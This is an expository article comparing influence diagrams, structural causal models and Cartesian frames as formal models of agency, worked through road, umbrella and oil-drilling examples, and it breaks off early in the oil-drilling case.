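# Formal models of agency: Cartesian frames, influence diagrams and causal intervention compared

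## Three ways to write down a choice

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of a situation in which someone or something, called the agent, makes a choice. The agent may be a person, a company, an animal or a machine. Some people build these models to find the best choice, and others to understand what something needs to count as an agent. Either way, the model must specify what the agent can control and what it can observe before it acts.

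Three formalisms represent a choice in different ways. An influence diagram is a graph in which special nodes mark the decision and the payoff. A structural causal model is a set of equations, and an act is a change to one of them. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do and a column for each way the rest of the world might be. The three overlap a good deal, and one can often translate a problem from one into another. The translation usually keeps most of the problem but loses some particular part. Which part is lost, and whether it matters, depends on the problem, so the formalisms have to be compared case by case.

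### A driver, two roads and the weather

Any model of a choice must contain the options, what the agent knows when choosing, and what follows from each option. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, have a small example with most of this in it. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway. The highway always gets her there on time. The seaside road is as fast and has a fine view when the sun shines, but in rain she arrives late and sees nothing. On the paper's scale of how much she likes each outcome, the seaside road scores 7 in sun and 1 in rain, and the highway scores 5 in any weather. (The original also has a cloudy day, on which both roads score 5.)

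A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. Two roads and two kinds of weather give four possible worlds, and the set of them is usually called W. These worlds leave out the colour of her car; including it, with two possible colours, would give eight. An event is a set of possible worlds. "It rains" is the event that contains the two rainy worlds. A variable sorts the worlds by some feature, so Weather has the value "rain" in two of them and "sun" in the other two.

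The scores are utilities, numbers that measure how good each world is for the agent. To compare the roads she also needs probabilities, which the original example does not have. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.4. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

- seaside road: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.6
- highway: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5

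If she knows nothing more, the highway is slightly better.

Now suppose she hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that B holds. The forecast correctly predicts sun with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and wrongly predicts it with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So P(sun | forecast of sun) is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86, up from 0.6.

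If she hears a forecast first, she chooses a policy rather than a single road. A policy is a rule that gives a choice for every possible observation. With two forecasts and two roads, there are four policies.

| Policy | If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is sun | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always seaside | seaside | seaside | 4.60 |
| Always highway | highway | highway | 5.00 |
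| Follow the forecast | highway | seaside | 5.64 |
| Defy the forecast | seaside | highway | 3.96 |

Without the forecast, she could choose only from the first two rows. In the model, then, having more knowledge means having more policies to choose from, which will be important for Cartesian frames. If she could see the actual weather before setting out, she would do better still, with an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2.

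### Graphs and missing arrows

Nothing above involves cause and effect. The probabilities link forecast and weather, but they would be the same if the forecast caused the weather. Graphs are the usual way to add causal information, though they begin as a way to keep track of probabilities.

A directed acyclic graph consists of nodes, one for each variable, and arrows between them, with no route that follows the arrows back to where it started. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y and Y a child of X. The descendants of X are all the nodes that one can reach from X along arrows. Add a third variable to the driver's problem, the surface of the seaside road, which is wet on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of sunny ones (a cleaning lorry comes by now and then). The natural graph is

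Forecast ← Weather → Surface

A graph with probabilities attached in this way is a Bayesian network. The probability of a whole combination of values is the product of each node's probability given its parents (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025, *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*). In this example, the product is P(weather) × P(forecast | weather) × P(surface | weather).

Forecast and Surface have no arrow between them and are correlated only because both depend on the weather. The road is wet with probability 0.68 after a forecast of rain and 0.21 after a forecast of sun. Once the driver knows that it is raining, the road is wet with probability 0.9 whatever the forecast was.

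The general rule for reading such facts off a graph is d-separation. Take any path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and let Z be the set of variables whose values one already knows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, state the standard conditions. Z blocks the path if the path contains

- a chain X → M → Y or a fork X ← M → Y whose middle node M is in Z, or
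- a collider X → M ← Y where neither M nor any descendant of M is in Z.

If a set of nodes Z blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z under any probabilities that fit the graph. In the driver's graph, the only path from Forecast to Surface is a fork at Weather. Weather blocks that path, so Forecast and Surface are independent given Weather.

Colliders work the opposite way, because learning a common effect can make two independent causes dependent. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize. Suppose the coins are fair and the contestant wins if they match. The first spin carries no information about the second. But if we learn that the contestant won and that the first coin landed heads, we know the second landed heads too.

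In the contest, the first coin taken alone is also independent of the prize, even though an arrow joins the two, because the contestant wins half the time whichever way the coin lands. So a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, which only allows for a dependence that particular probabilities may cancel.

Leaving out an arrow that belongs in a diagram can be expensive. Shachter reports that for years the accepted model of bidding for contracts implicitly assumed that a firm which knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. But each bid is a separate noisy signal of the value, just as a forecast and a wet road are separate signals of rain. A driver who hears a forecast of rain should put the chance of rain at 0.73, and raise it to 0.96 if she then finds the road wet. Oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases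 on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971.

### Equations and interventions

Reversing one arrow of the driver's graph gives Forecast → Weather → Surface. This is a chain, and conditioning on Weather blocks it, as it did in the fork. The two graphs imply the same independencies and fit exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of observing the forecast, the weather and the road surface could distinguish them. They differ in what they predict would happen if someone tampered with the forecast.

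A structural causal model makes that difference precise. It consists of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and from background noise of its own, where the noise terms are independent of one another and carry all the randomness. For the driver:

- Weather = rain with probability 0.4, otherwise sun
- Forecast = the actual weather if the forecaster is right (probability 0.8), otherwise the opposite
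- Surface = wet in rain and dry in sun if nothing unusual happens (probability 0.9), otherwise the opposite

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. If a prankster breaks into the weather service's website and makes it show sun, the intervention is do(Forecast = sun). It replaces the second equation and keeps the first and third, so the road is wet with probability 0.42, as on any other day. When the service itself announces sun, the probability is 0.21. In the product of probabilities, the intervention removes the factor for the forecast and keeps the rest. In the model with the arrow reversed, the equation for Weather would contain Forecast, so the prank would make the road less likely to be wet.

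Shachter makes the same point with a fuel tank, its gauge, and a mission that needs a full tank. In one graph the tank's being full causes the gauge reading, in another the reading causes the tank to be full, and the two graphs are probabilistically indistinguishable. Someone would have to manipulate the gauge to find out which is right.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, if we see a forecast of sun, we can infer that the road is less likely to be wet. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone did something, such as change the forecast. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already occurred would have turned out if something had been different.

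Counterfactuals need a level of their own because two models with different equations can agree on every observation and experiment but disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the forecast promised sun and it rained, and we want to know what the forecast would have been if the day had been sunny. In the model above, the forecaster must have been in the "wrong" state that day. Intervening on the weather leaves the noise unchanged, so she would have been wrong again and forecast rain. A second forecaster tracks the weather perfectly on 60% of days, announces sun regardless on 20%, and announces rain regardless on 20%. She too is right 80% of the time in rain and 80% of the time in sun. Her records would look like the first forecaster's, as would the results of any experiment that changed the weather or the forecast and counted what followed. But on the day in question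 she must have been announcing sun regardless, so she would still have forecast sun if the day had been sunny.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) contains a general theorem behind this: data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. Answering those questions takes an assumption about mechanisms that some researchers would rather not make. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal frameworks, also mentions the decision-theoretic approach, which defines causation through conditional independence among decisions, observations and consequences, without counterfactuals or structural equations. The first two levels are enough for choosing a road, but some of the later cases need the third.

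### The influence diagram

The equations above leave out the driver. Adding a variable Route with an equation such as "highway with probability 0.7" would describe her habits, but not what she could do or what she knows when she chooses.

An influence diagram keeps a place for the choice and leaves it empty. It is a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain quantities and have probabilities, as in a Bayesian network. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, stand for what the agent chooses. Utility nodes hold the numbers that she wants to be large, and if there are several, the total is their sum. For the driver who hears a forecast the diagram has four nodes and four arrows:

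- Weather → Forecast
- Forecast → Route
- Weather → Satisfaction
- Route → Satisfaction

Weather and Forecast are chance nodes, Route is the decision node, and Satisfaction is the utility node. Shachter draws the same diagram for someone who picks a holiday activity after a long-range weather forecast.

The arrow Forecast → Route is an information link, which means that the driver knows the forecast when she chooses, not that the forecast pushes her towards a particular route. She knows only the variables with arrows directly into Route. Weather leads to Route only through Forecast, so she chooses without knowing the weather itself. Adding an arrow from Weather to Route would raise the best she can expect from 5.64 to 6.2, while removing the Forecast link instead would lower it to 5.

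A decision node has no probability distribution until someone picks a policy. Everitt and colleagues state this most clearly, in a hybrid model that they credit to an earlier proposal by Philip Dawid. Every chance node and utility node has an equation with its own noise term, but the decision node has no equation. A policy is a function that selects one of the available choices based on the values of the decision's parents, plus a noise term if the agent wants to randomise. Using the policy as the decision node's equation gives an ordinary structural causal model, which supports interventions and counterfactuals as before. An optimal policy gives the highest expected total utility, which for the driver means following the forecast.

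There are two easily confused ways to set Route. A policy is an equation for the node and may use whatever the information links supply. The intervention do(Route = seaside) overrides any policy and cuts the node off from its parents. A roadblock that sends everyone along the coast is an intervention. If the driver would otherwise have followed the forecast, it lowers her expected utility to 4.6, the same as under the policy "always seaside".

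The other arrows in an influence diagram need not represent cause and effect, as Everitt and colleagues point out. An arrow between two chance nodes may just mean that the modeller found it convenient to assess one probability conditional on the other. When the arrows do represent cause and effect, the graph is a causal influence diagram. Shachter gives a test, based on intervention, for whether a Bayesian network is causal. The modeller picks an uncertain variable, supposes that the agent could control it completely, cuts the arrows into it and turns it into a decision node. The network is causal if the result is a valid influence diagram whichever variable is picked. One of the two fuel gauge graphs passes this test and the other fails.

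The diagram also has a single decision-maker. Vonk and colleagues describe the extension to several agents, in which each has its own decision and utility nodes and game-theoretic concepts replace plain maximisation.

### The Cartesian frame

The third formalism starts with much less. There are no arrows in it, no probabilities and no utilities. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of environments, and the dot is an evaluation function that takes an option a and an environment e and returns the possible world a · e that results. If A and E are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with options as rows and environments as columns. For the driver without a forecast:

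| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **seaside** | late, no view | on time, fine view |
| **highway** | on time by highway, in rain | on time by highway, in sun |

The entries are the four possible worlds, and this table is the whole model. One can add utilities afterwards by applying a function that assigns each world a number. The result is another frame of the same shape, with rows (1, 7) and (5, 5). Both highway worlds now have the entry 5, since she likes them equally.

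*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the post that first presented the idea, describes the rows as possible ways for the agent to be, a broader term than "action" or "output". A row can be a reflex, a whole policy, or a year's worth of decisions. The columns can hold anything outside the agent, including what other agents do. Nothing in the triple makes one side the agent, because swapping A with E and transposing the matrix gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is the environment.

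The aim is to derive from the table what a modeller specifies by hand in other models. An event is controllable in a frame if some option guarantees it and some option rules it out, whatever the environment. It is observable if, for any two options, some option copies the first when the event holds and the second when it does not. In the table above, the driver controls whether she goes by the coast, but she cannot observe the rain, because no row means "seaside in sun, highway in rain". An influence diagram would represent her ignorance of the rain with a missing information link instead of a missing row.

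A Cartesian frame is a Chu space, an object that logicians and category theorists already knew. *Introduction to Chu Spaces* defines one as a set of points, a set of states and a matrix whose entries come from some fixed alphabet. Garrabrant uses the set of possible worlds as the alphabet, and writes that only the interpretation in terms of agency is his own. The matrix also resembles the table used by Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for choice under uncertainty became standard in decision theory. Savage's table has acts as rows, states of the world as columns and outcomes as entries. Garrabrant and colleagues accept the comparison and call a frame a generalised decision matrix. Savage went on to derive probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences among acts, whereas the work on frames examines how acts combine and how they look at different levels of description,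 before anyone evaluates them.

Set side by side, the formalisms put the same ingredients in different places.

| | Structural causal model | Influence diagram | Cartesian frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | values that an intervention could set | values of a decision node | rows |
| What the agent knows | no special place | information links | which rows exist |
| What follows | equations | chance and utility nodes | entries of the matrix |
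| Probabilities | yes, on the noise | yes, except at decisions | none |
| Utilities | none | yes | none, though one can add them |
| Variables | fixed in advance | fixed in advance | none; any set of worlds is an event |

### Where the three came from

Influence diagrams came from decision analysts, consultants and engineers who helped companies and governments make large, uncertain choices. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and present it as a way to avoid awkward work with decision trees. A tree has to branch in the order the agent learns things. The driver hears the forecast before she meets the weather, so her tree must start with the forecast, and someone has to compute the chance of rain given each forecast before drawing it. In an influence diagram, the arrow can run from weather to forecast, the direction in which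 people find the probabilities easier to judge, and the information link shows what the driver knows when she chooses. Shachter credits the first full account of such graphs to a 1976 report by Miller and colleagues, including Howard and Matheson, and to a paper by Howard and Matheson that he dates to 1984.

Influence diagrams had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning. *Influence diagrams – historical and personal perspectives* (2005) attributes this to their initial lack of a formal foundation. Bayesian networks had one by definition, and they became the centre of the field.

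Causal modelling goes back further, to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Its modern form emerged in the 1990s from Pearl's papers and the work of the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* singles out the books by Pearl and by those three as particularly influential.

Cartesian frames are much younger. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the theory in a series of online posts in October and November 2020, and his 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presented part of it to philosophers. Garrabrant sums up the project as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's".

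The Hutter in that phrase is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment wholly separate from it. Garrabrant also wants a general theory of agents, but one in which the line between agent and environment is only one of many ways to divide the world. The objects from game theory are normal-form games, which are tables showing the result of each pair of strategies the two players can pick. Pearl's reasoning means inferring hidden structure from a bare mathematical object. Pearl infers a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution, and Garrabrant similarly starts from a table and tries to infer control, observation, time and the relations between an agent and its parts.

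Pearl's method begins with a list of variables that someone has already chosen. Garrabrant rejects this starting point and would prefer to start from possible worlds alone and derive the variables, or to work with several incompatible lists at once. This is ambitious, and the definitions so far do not show whether the table is rich enough to support it.

The following eight cases apply the question to problems small enough to work by hand. Each is worked with numbers in every formalism that can express it, to show where the answers agree and what one version includes that another omits. Some cases need more than the basic definitions. For instance, a choice that someone has predicted in advance needs mechanism variables, which are extra nodes whose values determine how other variables depend on their parents. The first case, in which a person at the door decides whether to take an umbrella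 when it might rain, needs only the basic definitions.

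## Taking an umbrella: control and observation

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses three versions of a person's decision about whether to take an umbrella to show what control and observation mean in a frame. In the first, she chooses without knowing the weather. In the second, she can look outside before choosing. In the third, a meteor may strike before she is born. The examples are small enough that one can list every event.

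The four ordinary worlds are ur (umbrella in rain), us (umbrella in sun), nr (no umbrella in rain) and ns (no umbrella in sun). The original example has no probabilities or utilities, so suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and her utilities are 10 for ns, 8 for us, 6 for ur and 0 for nr.

### Choosing blind

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

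The matching influence diagram is Weather → Comfort ← Umbrella, with Umbrella as the decision node and Comfort as the utility node. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should take it.

An event in a frame is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside it, preventable if some row lies entirely outside it, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. The event that she has an umbrella, {ur, us}, is controllable, since she can take one or leave it at home. The event that she stays dry, {ur, us, ns}, is only ensurable. She can guarantee staying dry by taking the umbrella, but she can't guarantee getting wet, because leaving the umbrella at home gets her wet only if it rains.

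Rain is the event {ur, nr}. She cannot ensure, prevent or observe it. To observe it, she would need an option that matches "umbrella" in rain and "no umbrella" in sun, and the matrix has no such row.

### Looking outside first

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only in sun** | nr | us |

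In the diagram the only change is an information link from Weather to Umbrella. The best policy is now the third row, worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4, so a look outside gains her 1.2. (The look is free here, unlike the test that an oil company buys in the next case.)

Looking also gives her control over the events {ur, ns}, in which her umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, in which it doesn't. The diagram has a decision node for the umbrella but none for matching, which makes carrying the umbrella her act and matching a consequence. Garrabrant points out that the matrix doesn't contain this distinction. One could take "match" and "mismatch" as her two basic acts and describe always carrying an umbrella as the policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun.

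Observation requires all four rows. Suppose she never looks outside, but her flatmate does and brings her an umbrella exactly when it rains. She can take an umbrella, leave it, or rely on the flatmate. Relying on the flatmate gives her ur in rain and ns in sun, so she can reach the full 8.4. But she still doesn't observe the rain, because no row gives her an umbrella in sun but not in rain.

Adding a second flatmate, who brings an umbrella exactly when the sun shines, supplies the fourth row and makes the matrix the same as when the agent looks for herself. By the definition, she therefore observes the rain, although she never sees it. An influence diagram distinguishes the two situations. With the flatmates, the decision node has four values and no information link, and a separate chance node combines her choice with the weather to determine whether she has an umbrella.

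### The meteor

| | rain | sun | meteor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **umbrella only in sun** | nr | us | m |

The extra column removes all of her control. Every row now contains the world m, so she cannot prevent any event that includes m or ensure any event that excludes it. Every event either includes or excludes m, so none is controllable.

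The meteor's probability doesn't affect this. If the chance of a meteor is one in a million and that outcome has utility 0, her best expected utility falls by less than 0.00001, but she still goes from controlling four events to none.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive and offers two ways around it. The first is to count ensurable events as the agent's outputs. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the event that she carries an umbrella unless a meteor strikes. The second is to delete columns, an operation called assuming. If we assume there is no meteor, the third column disappears and her four controllable events return. She also counts as observing the meteor, although she doesn't live to see it, because all her options have the same outcome in that column.

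Here are the full lists for the three versions, where ∅ is the empty event.

| | Blind | Looks first | Looks first, meteor possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensurable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} and all larger events | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} and all larger events | {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m}, {ur, ns, m}, {nr, us, m} and all larger events |
| Preventable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} and all smaller events | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} and all smaller events | the same as when she looks first |
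| Controllable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | none |
| Observable | ∅, W | ∅, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W | ∅, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m} and all their unions |

The third version is awkward to draw as an influence diagram. If Weather gets a third value, "meteor", the decision node must still have a value when the meteor strikes, so the diagram assigns her a decision even in a world where she was never born. An extra node, Outcome, can then map all such cases to m.

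The modeller must also decide whether the agent would see the meteor coming. If she would, there are eight policies, one for each way of responding to rain, sun and meteor. If the meteor instead has its own node with no link to the decision, there are four. The two frames differ only in duplicate rows and columns, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such frames biextensionally equivalent. Deleting the duplicates leaves the matrix above in both cases.

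### Why no event is both controllable and observable

In each version, no event is both controllable and observable. This is true of every frame with at least one environment. The proof uses the lemma that if an event S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

Suppose some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is in S and a₁ · e is not. If S were observable, there would be an option a that copies a₁ when S holds and a₀ when it doesn't. Consider the world a · e.

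- If a · e is in S, then a copies a₁, so a · e = a₁ · e, which is outside S.
- If a · e is outside S, then a copies a₀, so a · e = a₀ · e, which is in S.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such option exists and S is not observable. The option would have to produce the opposite of its own result, much like someone who reads a prediction of her own choice and then does the opposite, as in Newcomb's problem.

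If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside. Every column therefore has an entry in S and an entry outside it, so by the lemma S is not observable, which proves the theorem. The theorem requires at least one column, because in a frame with one option and no environments, every event is vacuously controllable and observable.

The converse of the lemma is false. In the blind version, the "rain" column is entirely rainy and the "sun" column entirely sunny, but she cannot observe the rain because two rows are missing. The lemma also implies that an event she can both ensure and observe must contain every world in the matrix. If she can ensure S, some row lies inside S, so every column has an entry in S. If she can also observe S, then by the lemma every column lies entirely inside S.

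*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in the same series, gives a second proof. It treats an agent who can observe the rain as two agents, one who chooses what to do in rain and one who chooses what to do in sun. Garrabrant's slides for a 2020 talk show how their frames, each with two rows and one column, combine into the four-row matrix, which has one row for each of the 2 × 2 pairs of choices. The environment determines which of the two agents acts, so the whole agent can ensure an event only if both of them can. She therefore cannot ensure rain, because the sun agent cannot, or prevent it, because the rain agent cannot.

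The rules for drawing influence diagrams impose a similar restriction. She cannot know anything downstream of her decision when she makes it, because the information link would complete a cycle. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the value of information only for variables that are not descendants of the decision. The theorem is more surprising for frames, which have neither arrows nor times. Garrabrant takes this as a hint that one could recover the order of events from the table alone.

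### One row or one column

Now suppose she has no choices and the environment picks among the four worlds. Her frame has one row and four columns. She controls nothing, but all sixteen events are observable. Under every conditional policy, she would take her only option whether or not the event happens, and she already does that.

Transposing this matrix gives four rows and one column, the frame of an agent who picks the world. She observes only ∅ and W, and controls the other fourteen of the sixteen events. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a glossary for the series, lists the standard symbols 1 for the bystander's frame and ⊥ for the all-powerful agent's.

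Cartesian frames conflict with the intuition that an all-powerful agent would see everything and that a powerless one, who cannot react to anything, would be effectively blind. Garrabrant replies that observation in a frame concerns what an agent can make her choices depend on, not going to look at something. The reply is consistent, but observability is then a poor guide to how much an agent knows when she has little to decide.

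It also means that adding options can remove an observation. If "umbrella" is the only row, she observes the rain. If we add "no umbrella", she no longer observes it, but she does again once we add the two conditional rows. By contrast, a new row can add controllable events but can't remove any.

### From a diagram to a frame

There seems to be no published translation from causal influence diagrams to Cartesian frames, but the definitions are enough to derive one for diagrams with a single decision. The derivation starts from the hybrid model in the previous section, in which every node except the decision has an equation and a noise term. D is the decision, and Pa is the set of its parents, the variables she observes. The frame is as follows.

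- The options are all functions from values of Pa to values of D.
- The environments are all settings of the other nodes' noise terms.
- The evaluation function uses the option as the equation for D, sets the noise, and solves the equations in the order of the arrows. The values of all the variables together make up the possible world.

In the blind diagram, Umbrella has no parents, so the agent's only options are the two constant ones. With the information link, her options are the four functions from two kinds of weather to two choices. The weather's noise has two settings in both diagrams, so the translation reproduces the first two matrices. Comfort depends only on the other two variables, so it creates no new worlds. The options are deterministic because giving a policy its own noise term would make the agent's coin tosses part of her environment.

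For a less trivial example, suppose that instead of looking outside she hears a forecast, which is right 80% of the time. There are now four environments. The table shows only whether she has an umbrella, but each possible world also includes the weather and the forecast at the top of its column.

| | rain, forecast rain | rain, forecast sun | sun, forecast sun | sun, forecast rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
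| **always take it** | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella |
| **never take it** | none | none | none | none |
| **follow the forecast** | umbrella | none | none | umbrella |
| **defy the forecast** | none | umbrella | umbrella | none |

In this frame, she observes the forecast but not the weather. The first and last columns have different weather, but in every row she makes the same choice in both.

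More generally, an event is observable exactly when the values of D's parents determine whether it happens, provided that D has at least two values and the possible worlds record which one she chose. The parents are upstream of D, so their values depend only on the environment.

Suppose first that the parents' values determine whether S holds. For any two options f and g, let h be the option that chooses as f does when the parent values make S hold and as g does otherwise. In every environment, h makes the same choice as the option it copies there, so the equations produce the same world. Therefore S is observable.

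For the other direction, suppose S is observable. By the lemma, the environment alone determines whether S holds. Suppose two environments e and e′ give the parents the same values p, but S holds in e and fails in e′. Let d and d′ be two different values of D. Since S is observable, some option h gives the same world as "always d" when S holds and the same world as "always d′" when it doesn't. Each world includes her choice, so h(p) must be d because of e, and d′ because of e′. A function can't have two values at p, so no such environments exist, and the parents determine whether S holds.

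Both conditions are necessary. If D has only one value, she is the powerless bystander, who observes everything. The meteor and the two flatmates break the second condition. The world m includes no information about a decision, and the flatmates' worlds specify whether she has an umbrella but not whom she asked. In both cases, she can observe something in the frame even though the diagram needs no information link for it.

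The graph gives no equally simple test for control. An arrow from D to a variable means that her choice may affect it, but she may control nothing about the variable if its noise can override her choice, as with a doctor whose treatment sometimes fails.

### What the translation loses

The frame for the forecast would be the same whether the forecaster were right 50% or 99% of the time, but the decision would differ. At 50% the forecast is worthless, and her best expected utility is 7.2, the same as with no forecast. At 80% it is 7.68, and at 99% it is 8.36. If the forecaster is always right and we delete the two columns that can no longer occur, the weather becomes observable. So the frame doesn't represent any degree of observation between none and perfect, although imperfect forecasts can provide almost all of the practical value. We can restore the missing information by attaching a probability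 to each environment.

The other loss is harder to repair. Suppose that her umbrella has a button. Let D = 1 if she presses it, X = 1 if the canopy opens, and Y = 1 if she hears a click. There are two possible mechanisms:

- X = D, Y = X: the canopy clicks as it locks into place.
- X = D, Y = D: the button itself clicks.

Neither model has any noise, so each frame has a single column. In both models, pressing the button gives D = X = Y = 1 and leaving it alone gives D = X = Y = 0, so the two frames are identical. The models differ when she leaves the button alone and a friend pulls the canopy open by hand, which is the intervention do(X = 1) with D = 0. There is then a click in the first model but not in the second.

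The frames cannot give this answer because neither matrix contains a world where the canopy is open and the button is untouched. A modeller who thinks of the friend in advance can make "friend pulls" and "friend doesn't pull" two environments. The frames then differ, because not pressing while the friend pulls leads to a click in one and silence in the other. With a structural causal model, the modeller doesn't have to think of the friend in advance, because the equations already cover interventions on every variable.

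### Plasticity and empowerment

The disjointness theorem concerns whole events, which an agent either controls or doesn't. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a comparable limit for influence that comes in degrees. In its model, an agent that produces actions takes turns with an environment that produces observations, and both may behave randomly.

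They measure influence in bits. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, so a perfect report of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Directed information adapts this to sequences and counts only influence that runs forward in time:

I(X → Y) = the sum over steps i of I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information the first sequence so far provides about the next element of the second, beyond what the second's own past provides. For a given agent and environment, empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues extend the definition to arbitrary stretches of time, so one can ask how observations in one period affect actions in another.

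We can treat the weather as a single observation that comes before the choice, with a 0.4 chance of rain. If she matches her umbrella to the weather, her plasticity is 0.97 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the weather. If she takes the umbrella whatever weather she sees, her plasticity is zero. In the frame she observes the rain either way, because observability depends on her options, while plasticity here depends on the policy she follows.

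In this setting, the agent's plasticity is exactly the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Cartesian frames have only half of this symmetry. If the agent observes an event that can happen but doesn't have to, then by the lemma some column lies entirely inside the event and another entirely outside it, so the environment controls the event in the transposed frame. But the environment can also control an event that the agent doesn't observe, as it does with the rain in the blind version.

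The quantitative trade-off follows from a conservation law. For a stretch of actions and a stretch of observations, the influence of the actions on the observations plus the influence of the observations on the actions equals the information the two stretches share, given what came before. This shared information cannot exceed the most that either stretch could carry, so the smaller of those two maximums limits the sum of empowerment and plasticity. With ten steps, and two possible actions and two possible observations at each, the limit is ten bits. Under mild assumptions, plasticity can reach the limit while empowerment is zero, and vice versa.

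Cartesian frames set no such limit on how much an agent can control and observe in total. When she could look outside, the number of events she controlled rose from two to four, and so did the number she observed. The theorem implies only that no single event can be both controlled and observed. The trade-off in bits also applies only within the same pair of time intervals, so an agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

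The two theories agree that a deterministic environment, like a frame with one column, leaves the agent nothing to respond to, and every agent in it has zero plasticity. They disagree about an agent that always does the same thing. Such an agent has zero plasticity, but in a Cartesian frame the bystander with one row observes everything. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, which would exclude the bystander.

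They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a random process determines the light, so the mouse learns the most about that process there. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room until, at the other end, the mouse has full control of the light and learns nothing about the process. In a Cartesian frame, the mouse would control the light only in the last room, because a lever that works 99 times in 100 does not guarantee the light's state.

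Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, tried to maximise plasticity directly. In a toy environment with two states and two actions, where plasticity can be at most one bit per step, their method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger grid, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action sent it to a random square, and it went to the random room. These results are preliminary, and the method does not quite maximise plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it, since policies that scored equally well in the two-state environment differed in total plasticity.

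## Drilling for oil: decisions in sequence

The umbrella carrier could look outside for free. When information costs money, the agent must first decide whether to buy it and then decide how to act, so a model must include both decisions and their order.

The standard example in decision analysis is the oil wildcatter, a prospector who drills in unproven ground. Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study* adapts it from Howard Raiffa's book *Decision Analysis*. The wildcatter must either drill at a site before her option on it expires or give up the site. The hole may be dry, wet or soaking. In thousands of dollars, after the cost of drilling, these outcomes are worth −70, 50 and 200, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Giving up the site is worth 0. She can first pay another 10 for a seismic test, which shows no structure (a bad sign), open structure (a fair one) or closed structure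 (a good one).

| | No structure | Open | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **dry** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **wet** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **soaking** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

SAS's *The DTREE Procedure*, a manual for decision-tree software, has the same probabilities in a version where the cost of drilling is also uncertain.

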